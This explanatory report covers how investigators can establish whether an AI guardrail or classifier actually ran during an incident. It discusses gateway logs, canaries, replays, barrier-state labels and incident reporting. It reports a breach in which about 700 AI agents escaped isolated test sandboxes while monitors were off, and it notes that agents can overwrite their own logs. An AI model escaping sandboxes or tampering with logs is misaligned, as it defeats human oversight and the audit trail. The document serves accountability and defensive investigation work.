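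LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* describes a gateway log with a different status for each of the three cases. An application that calls Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, directly can tell a safe verdict from a failed check. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the reply has one field for whether any filter found a violation and another for whether the filters ran.

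| Source | Checked and safe | Check failed | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of alarms only | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| LiteLLM gateway log | `success` | `guardrail_failed_to_respond` | `not_run` |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor called directly | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` and `SUCCESS` | `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE` | No reply, so the caller must log it |
| Gemini with Model Armor attached | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer |
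| Microsoft, documented examples | No filter details | Error object | No separate marker |

Customers can also attach Model Armor to the Google platform on which they run Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or isn't available in the region. The customer's application may then receive an ordinary answer, so Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that an answer with no sign of a block doesn't prove that the check ran. The customer can look up the check's results in Google's logging service only if they had already turned logging on.

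LiteLLM's log is better but has gaps. It has one entry for each guardrail that ran, so an investigator has to notice when an entry is missing. The entries have no field for the guardrail's version. The whole record can be missing if LiteLLM fails to build it.

The status is also reliable only if the guardrail's reply is accurate. As described earlier, Fiddler's guardrail can send LiteLLM the same reply for a failed check as for a clean message. LiteLLM would presumably log both as `success`, so the investigator would need Fiddler's own log to find the failure.

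A guardrail may also have checked only part of the text. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* describes two counts, the characters the guardrail covered and the total. If the guardrail covered 50,000 of 80,000 characters, a "safe" verdict is no evidence about the other 30,000.

### Settings, deployments and graphs

Without a record of the request, the investigator can try to find out how the company had configured the guardrail at 14:07. The current settings aren't enough, because staff may have changed them since March. Feature flags, which are settings that turn part of a program on or off without a new release, need particular care because they often apply to only some users. If a flag switched the classifier off for 5% of users on 3 March, the investigator needs to know whether this user was one of them.

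A guardrail that was "on" may have been in monitor-only mode. Google's basic command for applying Model Armor to all of a project's Gemini requests starts it in that mode, and it blocks nothing until the customer changes the setting. A developer can also override the project's settings for one request by naming a template (a saved set of filter settings), so the investigator needs to see the request as well as the project's settings. Model Armor can log changes to a template, but Google Cloud's *Configure logging* shows that this is an option within the template, so there may be no record of earlier changes.

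Deployment records show which version of the software was running on each surface and region. Suppose the company announced the classifier on 1 March but didn't install it on its European servers until 5 March. The classifier would not have checked a European user's messages on 3 March. Matching such records by hand is slow, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a single ledger for events in a model's tuning, deployment and monitoring.

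Capacity and timeout graphs can show whether the guardrail was overloaded or timing out, but they are easy to misread. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* notes that throttled requests, which AWS rejects because there are too many, count as neither invocations nor errors. If an application sends 1,000 texts for checking in a minute and AWS throttles 400, the graphs show 600 invocations and no errors. An investigator who divided errors by invocations would calculate a failure rate of 0%, even though 40% of the texts were not checked.

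AWS has a separate graph for throttled requests, but a more general method is to compare the number of answers the model produced with the number of verdicts the guardrail returned. If there are fewer verdicts than answers, some answers went unchecked, though the counts don't show which ones.

The investigator should next look for approvals of any bypass and compare the approved times with the configuration history. A signed request to switch the classifier off from 13:00 to 15:00 would be strong evidence of intent, but staff may have switched it off late or forgotten to switch it back on. A bypass with no approval suggests that the company's controls failed as well as its guardrail.

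Interviews are the weakest evidence of what happened at a particular minute, and staff may have reasons to protect themselves. But interviews are often the only evidence of why it happened, and staff may know about an emergency switch that the documentation doesn't mention. It is best to interview them early, while they still remember, and again once the logs are available.

### Can the investigator trust the log?

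An AI agent that can access its own log may be able to change it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The investigator should find out who or what could write to the log, and prefer a copy that the agent couldn't access.

A company can make tampering detectable by chaining its records. Each record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain. The system also signs each record with a secret key. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a check on agents' tool calls that produces such records. The whole check, including classification, took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, so the delay is a weak reason to leave it out.

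A chained log shows that nobody altered the entries later, but not that the entries were right when the software wrote them or that the software logged every request.

### What a canary can prove

An investigator can check whether a route is protected now by sending a canary, the harmless marked input that Liao used to find disconnected guardrails, and seeing whether the service blocks it. The investigator sends it through the same surface and region as the request under investigation, preferably from an account with the same settings. A canary sent straight to the model can miss a fault that affects only requests made through an agent.

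It is worth checking that the test can fail, by switching the guardrail off in a test environment and confirming that the canary gets through. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes developers who deliberately broke parts of a working agent system to see whether their checks would fail. One check still passed, which led them to 67 checks that tested nothing.

Even a good canary test in April is weak evidence of whether the guardrail ran on 3 March. If the service blocks the canary, staff may have repaired the guardrail since March, or the classifier may have been overloaded in March and idle in April. If the canary gets through, the guardrail may have broken after the incident.

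Records of earlier canaries are much more useful. Suppose the company sent one every day at 09:00. The service blocked it on 3 March and let it through on 4 March, so a lasting fault began during those 24 hours. If it was equally likely to begin at any moment in that period, there is a 21% chance that it had begun by 14:07 on 3 March.

But the harmful answer is itself evidence, because it would certainly pass a broken guardrail and would probably not pass a working one. If a working classifier catches 85% of such answers, the chance that it was already broken rises to

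0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.15) ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. Hourly canaries would usually settle the matter, at least for faults that last. They would still miss a timeout that affected only one request.

### Who holds the records?

The evidence is usually split between several companies, and the one that first learns of the harm may hold little of it.

| Party | Records it may hold | Why they may be missing |
|---|---|---|
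| Model provider | Model versions and the verdicts of its own classifiers | It has deleted them, or agreed with the customer not to store them |
| Cloud host | Guardrail graphs, request logs and changes to settings | The customer never turned on the logs |
| Gateway vendor | Routes, errors and verdicts, if it runs the gateway | The customer runs the gateway itself |
| Deployer | Users' messages, feature flags and approvals | It never logged the verdicts, or deleted the messages to protect privacy |

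The cloud host's records depend heavily on choices the customer made before the incident. The security company Trend Micro says Amazon Bedrock doesn't log model requests and answers by default. Customers also have to configure the logging of guardrail checks, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering, so the deployer may have the only copy of the text.

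*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the split with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm's logs show that its policy checks ran as configured, and the provider can link the behaviour to poisoned training data. A regulator with only the assistant's outputs can't tell which of the possible causes is responsible, and the provider has already updated the model when the regulator investigates. The paper proposes a verifiable, time-stamped link between each output and the model version and configuration that produced it. A similar link between outputs and guardrails would have settled much of the 3 March case.

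### How long do records last?

Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. On that schedule, a provider would have deleted an unflagged conversation from 3 March before the company learned of it 48 days later. The longer period might not help, because a classifier that never ran can't detect a violation, so the conversations it should have flagged are the most likely to be deleted early.

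Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest strict limits on who gets these agreements could at least reduce misuse. For other customers, they recommend a default retention period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation. They recommend longer periods for risky uses such as financial decisions.

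The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, though its duties take effect in stages. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that the six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone notices a slow attack, and that the law doesn't specify which fields to log for an agent's tool calls. A company could keep its logs for the full period and still be unable to show whether a check ran. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) would help, since it covers whether the logs record each use of an external AI component and its version.

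The investigator should first ask every party to stop deleting relevant records, starting with those that expire soonest. They should also ask for the request's identifier in each system and check whether the systems' clocks agree. A three-second difference could make a late verdict look like it arrived in time.

### What privacy rules prevent

Keeping every record is a poor solution because users tell chatbots about their health, finances and relationships, and EU data protection law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose. Guardrail logs can also leak. LiteLLM disclosed a fault that let secret request data, such as headers, enter its logs through some custom guardrails' responses. Anyone with access to the logs could read it. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research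 in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

An investigator can tell whether a guardrail ran without seeing the conversation. A status, a version number and two timestamps are enough, and they reveal much less about the user. A company could keep these for two years and delete the text after 30 days. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the text, so that if the user later produced a copy, the investigator could confirm that the guardrail had checked exactly those words. The company should use a secret key to make the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by guessing.

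Investigators need the full text to tell whether the guardrail would have caught the harm. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request.

### How to run a counterfactual replay

Once the investigator has established that the guardrail didn't run, a counterfactual replay, like the one OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face breach, can help show whether its absence mattered.

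The replay should use the guardrail version that would have been running at the time of the incident, because a newer one may include changes made in response to it. A setting such as "stable" doesn't identify the version, because the vendor can move that label to a new release. Model Armor's replies include the exact filter version, its release date and the date when Google expects to retire it. A replay may not be possible after that date, so the investigator shouldn't leave it until last.

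The investigator should also give the guardrail the input it would have received in March, including any earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results. Redaction can change the verdict. For example, the classifier may score a threat as fiction if the name and address have been removed. A streamed answer should be divided into the same pieces the guardrail would have received.

The threshold also has to match the one in use at the time of the incident. Suppose the classifier gives the explosives instructions a score of 0.45. It would have passed them in March, when the threshold was 0.5, but would block them in April if staff had since lowered the threshold to 0.4. Reporting the score as well as the verdict lets readers see how close the case was. If the guardrail writes its verdict as text and the wording varies between runs, the investigator should run it perhaps 20 times and report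 how often it flagged the instructions.

Next the investigator should run the same version of the classifier, at the same threshold, on ordinary traffic from the same period, because a classifier that flagged every message would do perfectly on the incident records but be useless in service. The sample needs to be large, because even if the classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless messages, the investigator can say with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about one in 1,000.

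The verdict must also arrive in time. An idle test server might return one in 200 milliseconds even if the queue in March would have delayed it by ten seconds. The investigator should repeat the replay under the load recorded at the time and apply the gateway's original deadline. If the guardrail only alerts staff, the investigator should add the time they would have needed to read the alert and stop the system.

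A replay of a single answer is fairly easy to interpret, because a block would have kept that answer from the user, although the user could have tried again. With an AI agent, an investigator can only guess what would have happened after the first block, so the time of the first alarm is more informative than the total number of alarms. The investigator should report how much of the harm had already happened by then.

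The report should also explain how the investigator chose the records. If the guardrail flags 18 of 20 randomly chosen records, its true detection rate on records like these is probably between 70% and 97%. If the investigator picked the 20 most alarming records, the result is a poor guide to how the guardrail would perform on the rest. If the guardrail didn't run because it was overloaded, a perfect replay would be evidence that it works when it runs, but the operator would still need to add capacity.

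## How should the gap be recorded?

An investigator should record what state the guardrail was in when the harmful request arrived, what state it should have been in, and why. A single label such as "failed" is not enough. Accident investigators have several sets of labels for barriers, but these sets classify some of the most common guardrail gaps differently, including cases where somebody switched the guardrail off.

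### Labels from accident investigation

McCulloch sorts barriers into five states by how they performed in an incident. The examples in the table apply his definitions to a chatbot.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | It was once properly in place, then stopped doing its job | A classifier crashes |
| Missing | Nobody ever fully put it into service | A company's rules require a classifier on a new interface, but nobody attaches it |
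| Unreliable | It worked this time, but there is evidence that it might not next time | A classifier blocks a bomb recipe a tenth of a second before the deadline |
| Inadequate | It works to its specification but doesn't stop the incident | A streaming filter stops an answer within its promised 1,000 characters, after the user has read a home address |
| Effective | It worked, and there is good reason to think it will again | A well-tested classifier blocks a bomb recipe in good time |

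To put a barrier into service, somebody has to identify the need for it, then specify, acquire, install and activate it. If the process breaks down at any point before activation, McCulloch calls the barrier missing. His example is a fire extinguisher that a standard required but nobody acquired.

*Barriers and Root Cause Analysis*, a blog post on quality management, has a simpler scheme with three labels: "failed", "not used" and "did not exist". It advises investigators to find all the relevant barriers first and not to worry about which label fits. It also suggests separating barriers that prevent the loss of control (the left side of the bow-tie) from those that limit the harm afterwards (the right side). The US Department of Energy workbook that Sklet cites has nearly the same three categories.

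Shell developed the Tripod Beta method in the 1990s, and the Energy Institute's *Tripod Beta*, now in its sixth version, is a guide to using it. The method's labels for barriers are failed, missing, inadequate and effective. A car's seat belt has failed if the mechanism is faulty or if the driver didn't wear it. It is inadequate if it worked normally but the crash was too violent for a belt to help. A barrier is missing if best practice called for it and the organisation never introduced it.

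The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) distinguishes only "missing" and "failed" barriers. Failed barriers include those that people deactivated, deliberately or by accident, those that the process bypassed, and those that failed because of unforeseen conditions or a flaw in the barrier itself.

The standard has few labels, but it adds detail through a worksheet, where the investigator records what each barrier was, how it performed, why it failed and how it affected the incident. In the worked example, a pipefitter using a jackhammer indoors hits a 13,200-volt cable. One barrier was a permit for indoor excavation, which nobody had obtained because neither the pipefitters nor the planner knew they needed one. Although "failed" is an odd word for a permit that nobody applied for, the worksheet entry shows what happened and suggests a repair.

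### Where the labels disagree

Nobody designed these schemes for AI, so the table below is an interpretation. Where a cell has two labels, the choice depends on details such as the guardrail's specified behavior.

| What happened | Five states | Failed, not used, did not exist | Tripod Beta | 2024 US standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail crashed, and requests went through | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
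| It timed out and failed open, as designed | Inadequate or failed | Failed | Inadequate or failed | Failed |
| Somebody switched it off | Failed | Not used | Failed | Failed |
| It had only ever run in monitor-only mode | Missing or inadequate | Not used | Missing or inadequate | Missing or failed |
| The rules required it on this surface, but nobody attached it | Missing | Did not exist | Missing | Missing |
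| It ran and wrongly passed the text | Inadequate or failed | Failed | Inadequate or failed | Failed |
| It timed out and failed closed | Unreliable | No label | Effective | No label |

The schemes classify the crash the same way, and they differ only in wording on the guardrail that nobody attached. They differ in substance on the guardrail that somebody switched off. McCulloch counts it as failed, and Tripod Beta treats an unworn seat belt the same way, but the three-part scheme lists the guardrail as "not used". This label seems better because "failed" suggests that an engineer should look for a fault, when it is more useful to ask who switched the guardrail off and why.

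"Not used" is still vague. It covers both a classifier that an administrator disabled to save money and one that a technician forgot to restore after maintenance. A company might prevent the first with an approval rule and the second with a test.

A guardrail that fails open as designed is harder to label. Suppose its specification requires a verdict within two seconds on 99.9% of answers and allows the rest through unchecked. If a bomb recipe is among the unchecked 0.1%, the guardrail has still met its specification, so it is labelled "inadequate". If the specification requires a check on every answer, the same timeout means the guardrail is labelled "failed". A vendor could therefore record fewer failures by writing the fail-open rule into the specification, without making anyone safer.

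Two separate questions from the checklist *Appendix F Barrier Analysis* would help here: whether any barrier was "not functioning as designed", and whether the design was adequate. When a timeout falls within the permitted 0.1%, the guardrail functioned as designed, but the design was inadequate for a service that people ask about explosives. The repair is to change the design, for example by adding a fallback check or making the guardrail fail closed.

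"Inadequate" also covers a guardrail that checked the bomb recipe and wrongly passed it while still meeting its specification. The label can therefore describe a problem of availability or of effectiveness. In the other schemes, "failed" is ambiguous in the same way. Whichever scheme they use, an investigator who wants to distinguish the two has to record whether the guardrail returned a verdict.

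### Can anything count as missing in hindsight?

After an accident, an investigator can easily think of a barrier that would have prevented it. If a chatbot has given somebody a bomb recipe, the investigator could say that the company lacked a second classifier, identity checks and a human reviewer for chemistry questions. Any of these might have helped, but the list could go on indefinitely, and its length depends more on the investigator's imagination than on how the company behaved.

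The definitions do little to prevent this. Guidance from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, describes barrier analysis as finding controls that "should have prevented the occurrence". An investigator could decide which controls meet that description entirely from the accident. McCulloch's definition has a similar weakness. The first step in putting a barrier into service is to identify the need for it. If nobody did, the process broke down at the start, so on a literal reading any barrier that nobody had thought of is missing. Tripod Beta limits the label to barriers that best practice called for, but people disagree about what best practice is for AI guardrails.

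Accident investigators have long known about the problem. EFCOG, an organisation of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, opens a report on investigation methods with a warning from Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash. He said that almost any decision can look worse "in the misleading light of hindsight". The International Atomic Energy Agency adds that it is especially easy to concentrate on what a person did not do. Explanations of this kind, such as "the company did not have a second classifier", encourage reinforcing rules and can distract investigators from what people actually did.

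A guardrail should count as missing only if there was a specific reason to expect it before the incident. The reason could be a standard that applied to the company, the company's own policy, a public claim, or the presence of the same guardrail on another route to the same model or service. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025) doesn't define "missing", but it supports this approach by requiring investigators to examine the policies, standards and requirements that applied to the accident. Under this rule, the human reviewer for chemistry questions would count as missing only if the company had promised one.

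Under this approach, a company could avoid ever having a missing guardrail by promising nothing and protecting no surface, while a more careful company with an ambitious safety policy could have a dozen. This might discourage companies from writing policies. External standards would help, but few specify which classifier belongs on which interface.

An investigator can separate the finding from the recommendation. The finding might be "no guardrail, and nothing required one", followed by a recommendation to introduce one. That is still a serious criticism of the company, and perhaps of its regulator, without implying that anyone broke a rule.

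Public claims are useful only if they are specific. "We check every answer before you see it" sets a clear expectation, but "safety is our priority" is so vague that almost any safeguard could be called missing. Companies often announce new safeguards after an incident, so an investigator shouldn't judge a July incident against a policy published in August.

Comparison with sister surfaces is the most debatable of the four grounds, since companies can have good reasons to protect them differently. For example, if a developer leaves a classifier off so that an approved security team can use a less restricted model, the classifier isn't missing. It would be fair to presume that a guardrail is missing unless the company can produce a reason for the difference that it recorded before the incident.

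In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered much of its other work but not the test from which the agents escaped. There is no public evidence that a rule required them there in July. Without the sister-surface ground, the monitors would therefore be recorded as a good idea that OpenAI hadn't applied to this test, rather than as missing. Recording them as missing seems fairer, because OpenAI had the tool and had already judged it worth using on similar work.

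### A proposed record

The proposed record below replaces the single label with ten fields. The first case continues the invented example of a chatbot that on 3 March gave a user instructions for making explosives, with the added assumption that the investigator has found a timeout. The second case describes the classifiers that OpenAI left off during its test.

| Field | Invented timeout | OpenAI's cyber classifiers |
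|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Output classifier, version 4.1 | Classifiers from OpenAI's commercial service |
| Surface | Mobile app, Europe | ExploitGym tests inside OpenAI |
| Intended state and its source | Check every answer before the user sees it (company policy of 1 February) | Off (OpenAI's first statement about the breach) |
| Actual state on demand | Running, but no verdict within two seconds, so the app displayed the answer | Off |
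| Reason | Traffic 20% above the classifier's capacity, and a gateway that fails open | To measure the models' maximum ability |
| Who decided | The platform team, which kept the vendor's default in November | Not public |
| Duration | 14:00 to 14:30 | Throughout the tests behind the breach, which staff began to stop on 19 July |
| Demands let through | One known, among 36,000 unchecked answers | Unknown, but about 700 agents joined the attack |
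| Compensating measures | None | Isolated sandboxes, which the agents escaped |
| Likely effect had it run | Would have blocked the answer (a replay scored it 0.91, and the threshold was 0.5) | Would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, largely by stopping the test |

Recording the intended state separately is especially useful in OpenAI's case. The classifiers were off, as OpenAI intended, so an investigator who looked only for departures from the plan would find nothing wrong with them. The weakness appears later in the record, where the only compensating measure is a sandbox that agents had already escaped.

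Readers would not have learned this from the labels. Under McCulloch's scheme, the classifiers would be "failed" if we treat them as a guardrail that OpenAI turned off for this test, or "missing" if we treat the test as a surface where OpenAI never activated them. The record avoids the need to choose between these labels.

Nearly all of the 36,000 unchecked answers in the invented case were probably harmless, so they don't count as demands let through. The investigator could run the classifier on a sample to estimate how many were harmful. If nobody has checked, the entry should be "unknown" rather than zero.

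The main model's trained refusal doesn't count as a compensating measure unless the operator strengthened it for the outage. It was already part of the normal protection, so counting it again would make the service look safer than it was. A person the operator assigned to review answers during the outage would count, provided they could stop an answer before the user saw it.

The investigator should also mark how certain each entry is. On the incident charts in the Department of Energy's standard, events supported by evidence have a solid outline and assumed events have a dashed one. In a written record, the labels "established", "inferred" and "unknown" would be enough. The classifier's two-second timeout might be established from the gateway's log, and the shortage of capacity inferred from a graph.

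Investigators may still disagree about some entries, particularly the likely effect. The Department of Energy's accident boards must include a section in their reports for any member who wants to give a different opinion, and it must identify where the facts, analysis or conclusions differ. A similar section would suit cases where one investigator finds a replay convincing and another thinks it was too easy.

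### How to fill in the reason

"Traffic exceeded capacity" explains the timeout but not why the service was so vulnerable to it. Tripod Beta traces a failed barrier back to a human action or omission, then to the conditions that made it likely, and finally to weaknesses in how the organisation works.

In the invented case, the action was keeping the vendor's fail-open default. One condition might be that the company judged the platform team on the chatbot's uptime, so an outage would count against the team but unchecked answers would not. The organisational weakness might be that nobody was responsible for the guardrail's availability. Changing the setting would prevent the same timeout from exposing users again, but making somebody responsible could also prevent a forgotten bypass or an interface with no guardrail attached.

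Describing what people did also reduces the hindsight problem. "The team kept the default because it had promised customers an uninterrupted service" is more informative than "the team did not configure the gateway correctly", and the team is more likely to confirm it. The entry for who decided should normally name a role or team rather than a person, because the aim is to find out where the company makes such decisions, and staff who fear personal blame may be less open about them.

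If nobody knows why a guardrail stopped working, it can help to compare the incident with a similar occasion when the guardrail worked. The Department of Energy calls this change analysis, and its worksheet has investigators compare what happened, when, where, who was involved and how managers controlled the work. If a classifier handled the same amount of traffic without trouble a week earlier, and the only difference is that the company has since installed a slower version, the investigator has a likely cause. The method works less well if the change was gradual or if nobody recorded it.

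### How "guardrail failed" leads to the wrong repair

If a report to the company's managers contained only the words "guardrail failed", they would probably assume that the classifier had misjudged the bomb recipe, and ask for a better one. Suppose the engineers then replace a classifier that catches 85% of harmful answers with one that catches 92%. The new one is larger, so on the same servers it can check 80 answers a second instead of 100.

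During the busy half-hour, 120 answers a second need checking. If harmful answers are evenly spread and the classifier discards those that have already timed out, the share it stops is

old classifier: (100 ÷ 120) × 0.85 ≈ 71%

new classifier: (80 ÷ 120) × 0.92 ≈ 61%.

The replacement would make the service safer at quiet times and less safe at busy ones, including when the incident happened. Adding enough servers for the old classifier to check all 120 answers would have raised its share to 85%. The managers would have been more likely to add those servers if the report had included the words "no verdict within two seconds".

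Labeling OpenAI's test "guardrail failed" could lead managers to make one of two mistakes. They might try to improve the classifiers, which would make no difference while the classifiers were off, or they might forbid anyone to switch them off, which would make it hard to measure what a model can do. Judging by the record, a stronger sandbox would be a better fix.

The error grows when a company combines its records. McCulloch recommends linking each incident to a general entry for the barrier involved, so the organisation can see how the barrier performs over time and whether a repair helped. He illustrates this with invented figures for a system that stops tanks from overflowing. Linking records this way is a good idea for guardrails because it could reveal a pattern that separate investigations miss.

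Suppose a chatbot company has 12 harmful answers in a year. Five followed timeouts, four came through an interface with no classifier, and three were misjudged by the classifier. If the company records all 12 as "failed", its chart will make the classifier look inaccurate, even though a perfectly accurate one would have stopped only the last three.

### What reporting forms ask

Few official reporting schemes specifically cover whether a guardrail was running. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description in plain language, and it must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company could mention a disabled classifier in the description, but the law doesn't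 list this among the required details.

The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. Article 73 of its AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or recruitment. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. An investigation would often reveal that a guardrail was off, but the article itself doesn't mention the state of guardrails or require the provider to report it. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these duties, which focuses on what counts as a serious incident and when an AI system has caused one.

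The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a root cause analysis, but did not explain how to conduct one. Under the final code, from July 2025, the analysis should include any failures or circumventions of the measures a company uses to reduce serious risks.

That wording should cover a classifier that crashed or one that an attacker bypassed. It less clearly covers one that a company switched off on purpose. McCulloch would call that a failure, but the company could reply that the classifier had neither failed nor been circumvented, because it was off by choice. A company that wanted to be open would report it anyway. The code would be stronger if it also covered safeguards that were off or had never been in place.

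Public databases depend on what outsiders can find out. Ezell and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's reporting work, among other efforts, do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes. The AI Incident Database relies largely on published accounts by people who rarely have access to a company's logs. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework to make reports from different places comparable. Adding a field for the state of guardrails would be useful only if companies filled it in, since outsiders would mostly have to leave it blank.

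Adding one multiple-choice question to the incident form would be a large improvement. For each guardrail that should have applied, the company could report whether the guardrail ran and allowed the request, ran and blocked it, returned no verdict, only recorded its verdict, was off, or was never deployed on that surface. The options should include "unknown", because the company may have to report an incident before it finishes investigating. It could supply the full record later.

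The question would add little work for a company that already keeps good logs, and having to answer "unknown" in every report might prompt other companies to start keeping them. A regulator can keep the answers confidential if companies worry that they would help attackers, and most of that risk disappears once the company has repaired the gap.

### Should operators log harmless outages?

Most guardrail outages do no harm. Suppose a service receives ten harmful requests a day and the main model refuses nine in ten. A one-hour outage would lead to about 0.04 harmful answers on average, so roughly 96% of such outages would produce none. An operator who recorded only the outages that led to harm would miss about 24 of every 25, and would have very little evidence of how often the guardrail breaks until somebody was hurt.

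The oil and gas industry has a similar problem, because major accidents are too rare to show how well its barriers are working. The American Petroleum Institute therefore ranks safety events in four tiers. The top two cover releases of dangerous material, and the lower two cover warnings such as demands on safety systems and poor maintenance. JPT's *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management by Applying Proactive Incident Investigation* argues that companies should investigate individual failed or impaired barriers as events in the lower tiers, and that this is even more important for prevention than analysing barriers after a major accident. The author's experience of using the method at oil and gas companies is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many accidents the method prevents.

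The same reasoning applies well to guardrails. If a classifier has gone down six times without harm, it is risky to assume the seventh outage will be harmless too, and the cause may be easier to repair before an incident than during one. McCulloch's "unreliable" state is useful here because it lets an operator record a guardrail that stopped the harm but came close to failing, which the three-part scheme does not.

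The main argument against logging is the volume. If a service handles a million requests a day and three in 1,000 time out, there will be 3,000 timeouts a day. Nobody could investigate them all, and staff who received a report about each one would soon stop reading them, so a serious fault could go unnoticed among the trivial entries.

This is a good reason not to investigate every outage, but operators can still log them all, because software can count timeouts automatically. The Department of Energy recommends a graded approach, in which the effort spent on an analysis depends on the seriousness of the problem and its actual and possible consequences. An operator could keep daily totals for isolated timeouts and complete the ten-field record only for longer outages, silent faults, deliberate bypasses and sudden increases in the timeout rate.

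Some outages that harmed no one deserve a full investigation because they were near misses. A U.S. Department of Energy inspection report uses this term for an incident in which only one barrier prevented a serious accident after others had failed. An outage was a near miss if, for example, a user asked for a bomb recipe while the classifier was down and only the model's own refusal stopped the answer. Once the classifier is working again, the operator can find such cases by running it on requests from the outage.

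The inspectors also found that some accidents recorded in one of the department's reporting systems were missing from another. Welders had needed medical treatment after their clothing caught fire, but nobody had reported these incidents in the system for safety occurrences. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. The engineers who keep a service running may record a classifier outage as a performance problem and close the entry when the servers recover, and the safety staff may never see it. Sending both teams the same record would prevent this with little extra work.

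Managers may not want a log of outages because it could embarrass the company, become evidence in a lawsuit or make their service look less reliable than a competitor's that records nothing. Regulators could reduce these deterrents by treating honest logging as a sign of good management. Companies also have reason to keep live information private, since attackers would like to know which guardrail is down. After repairing the faults, companies could publish monthly totals showing how many outages there were, how long they lasted and how many requests went unchecked.
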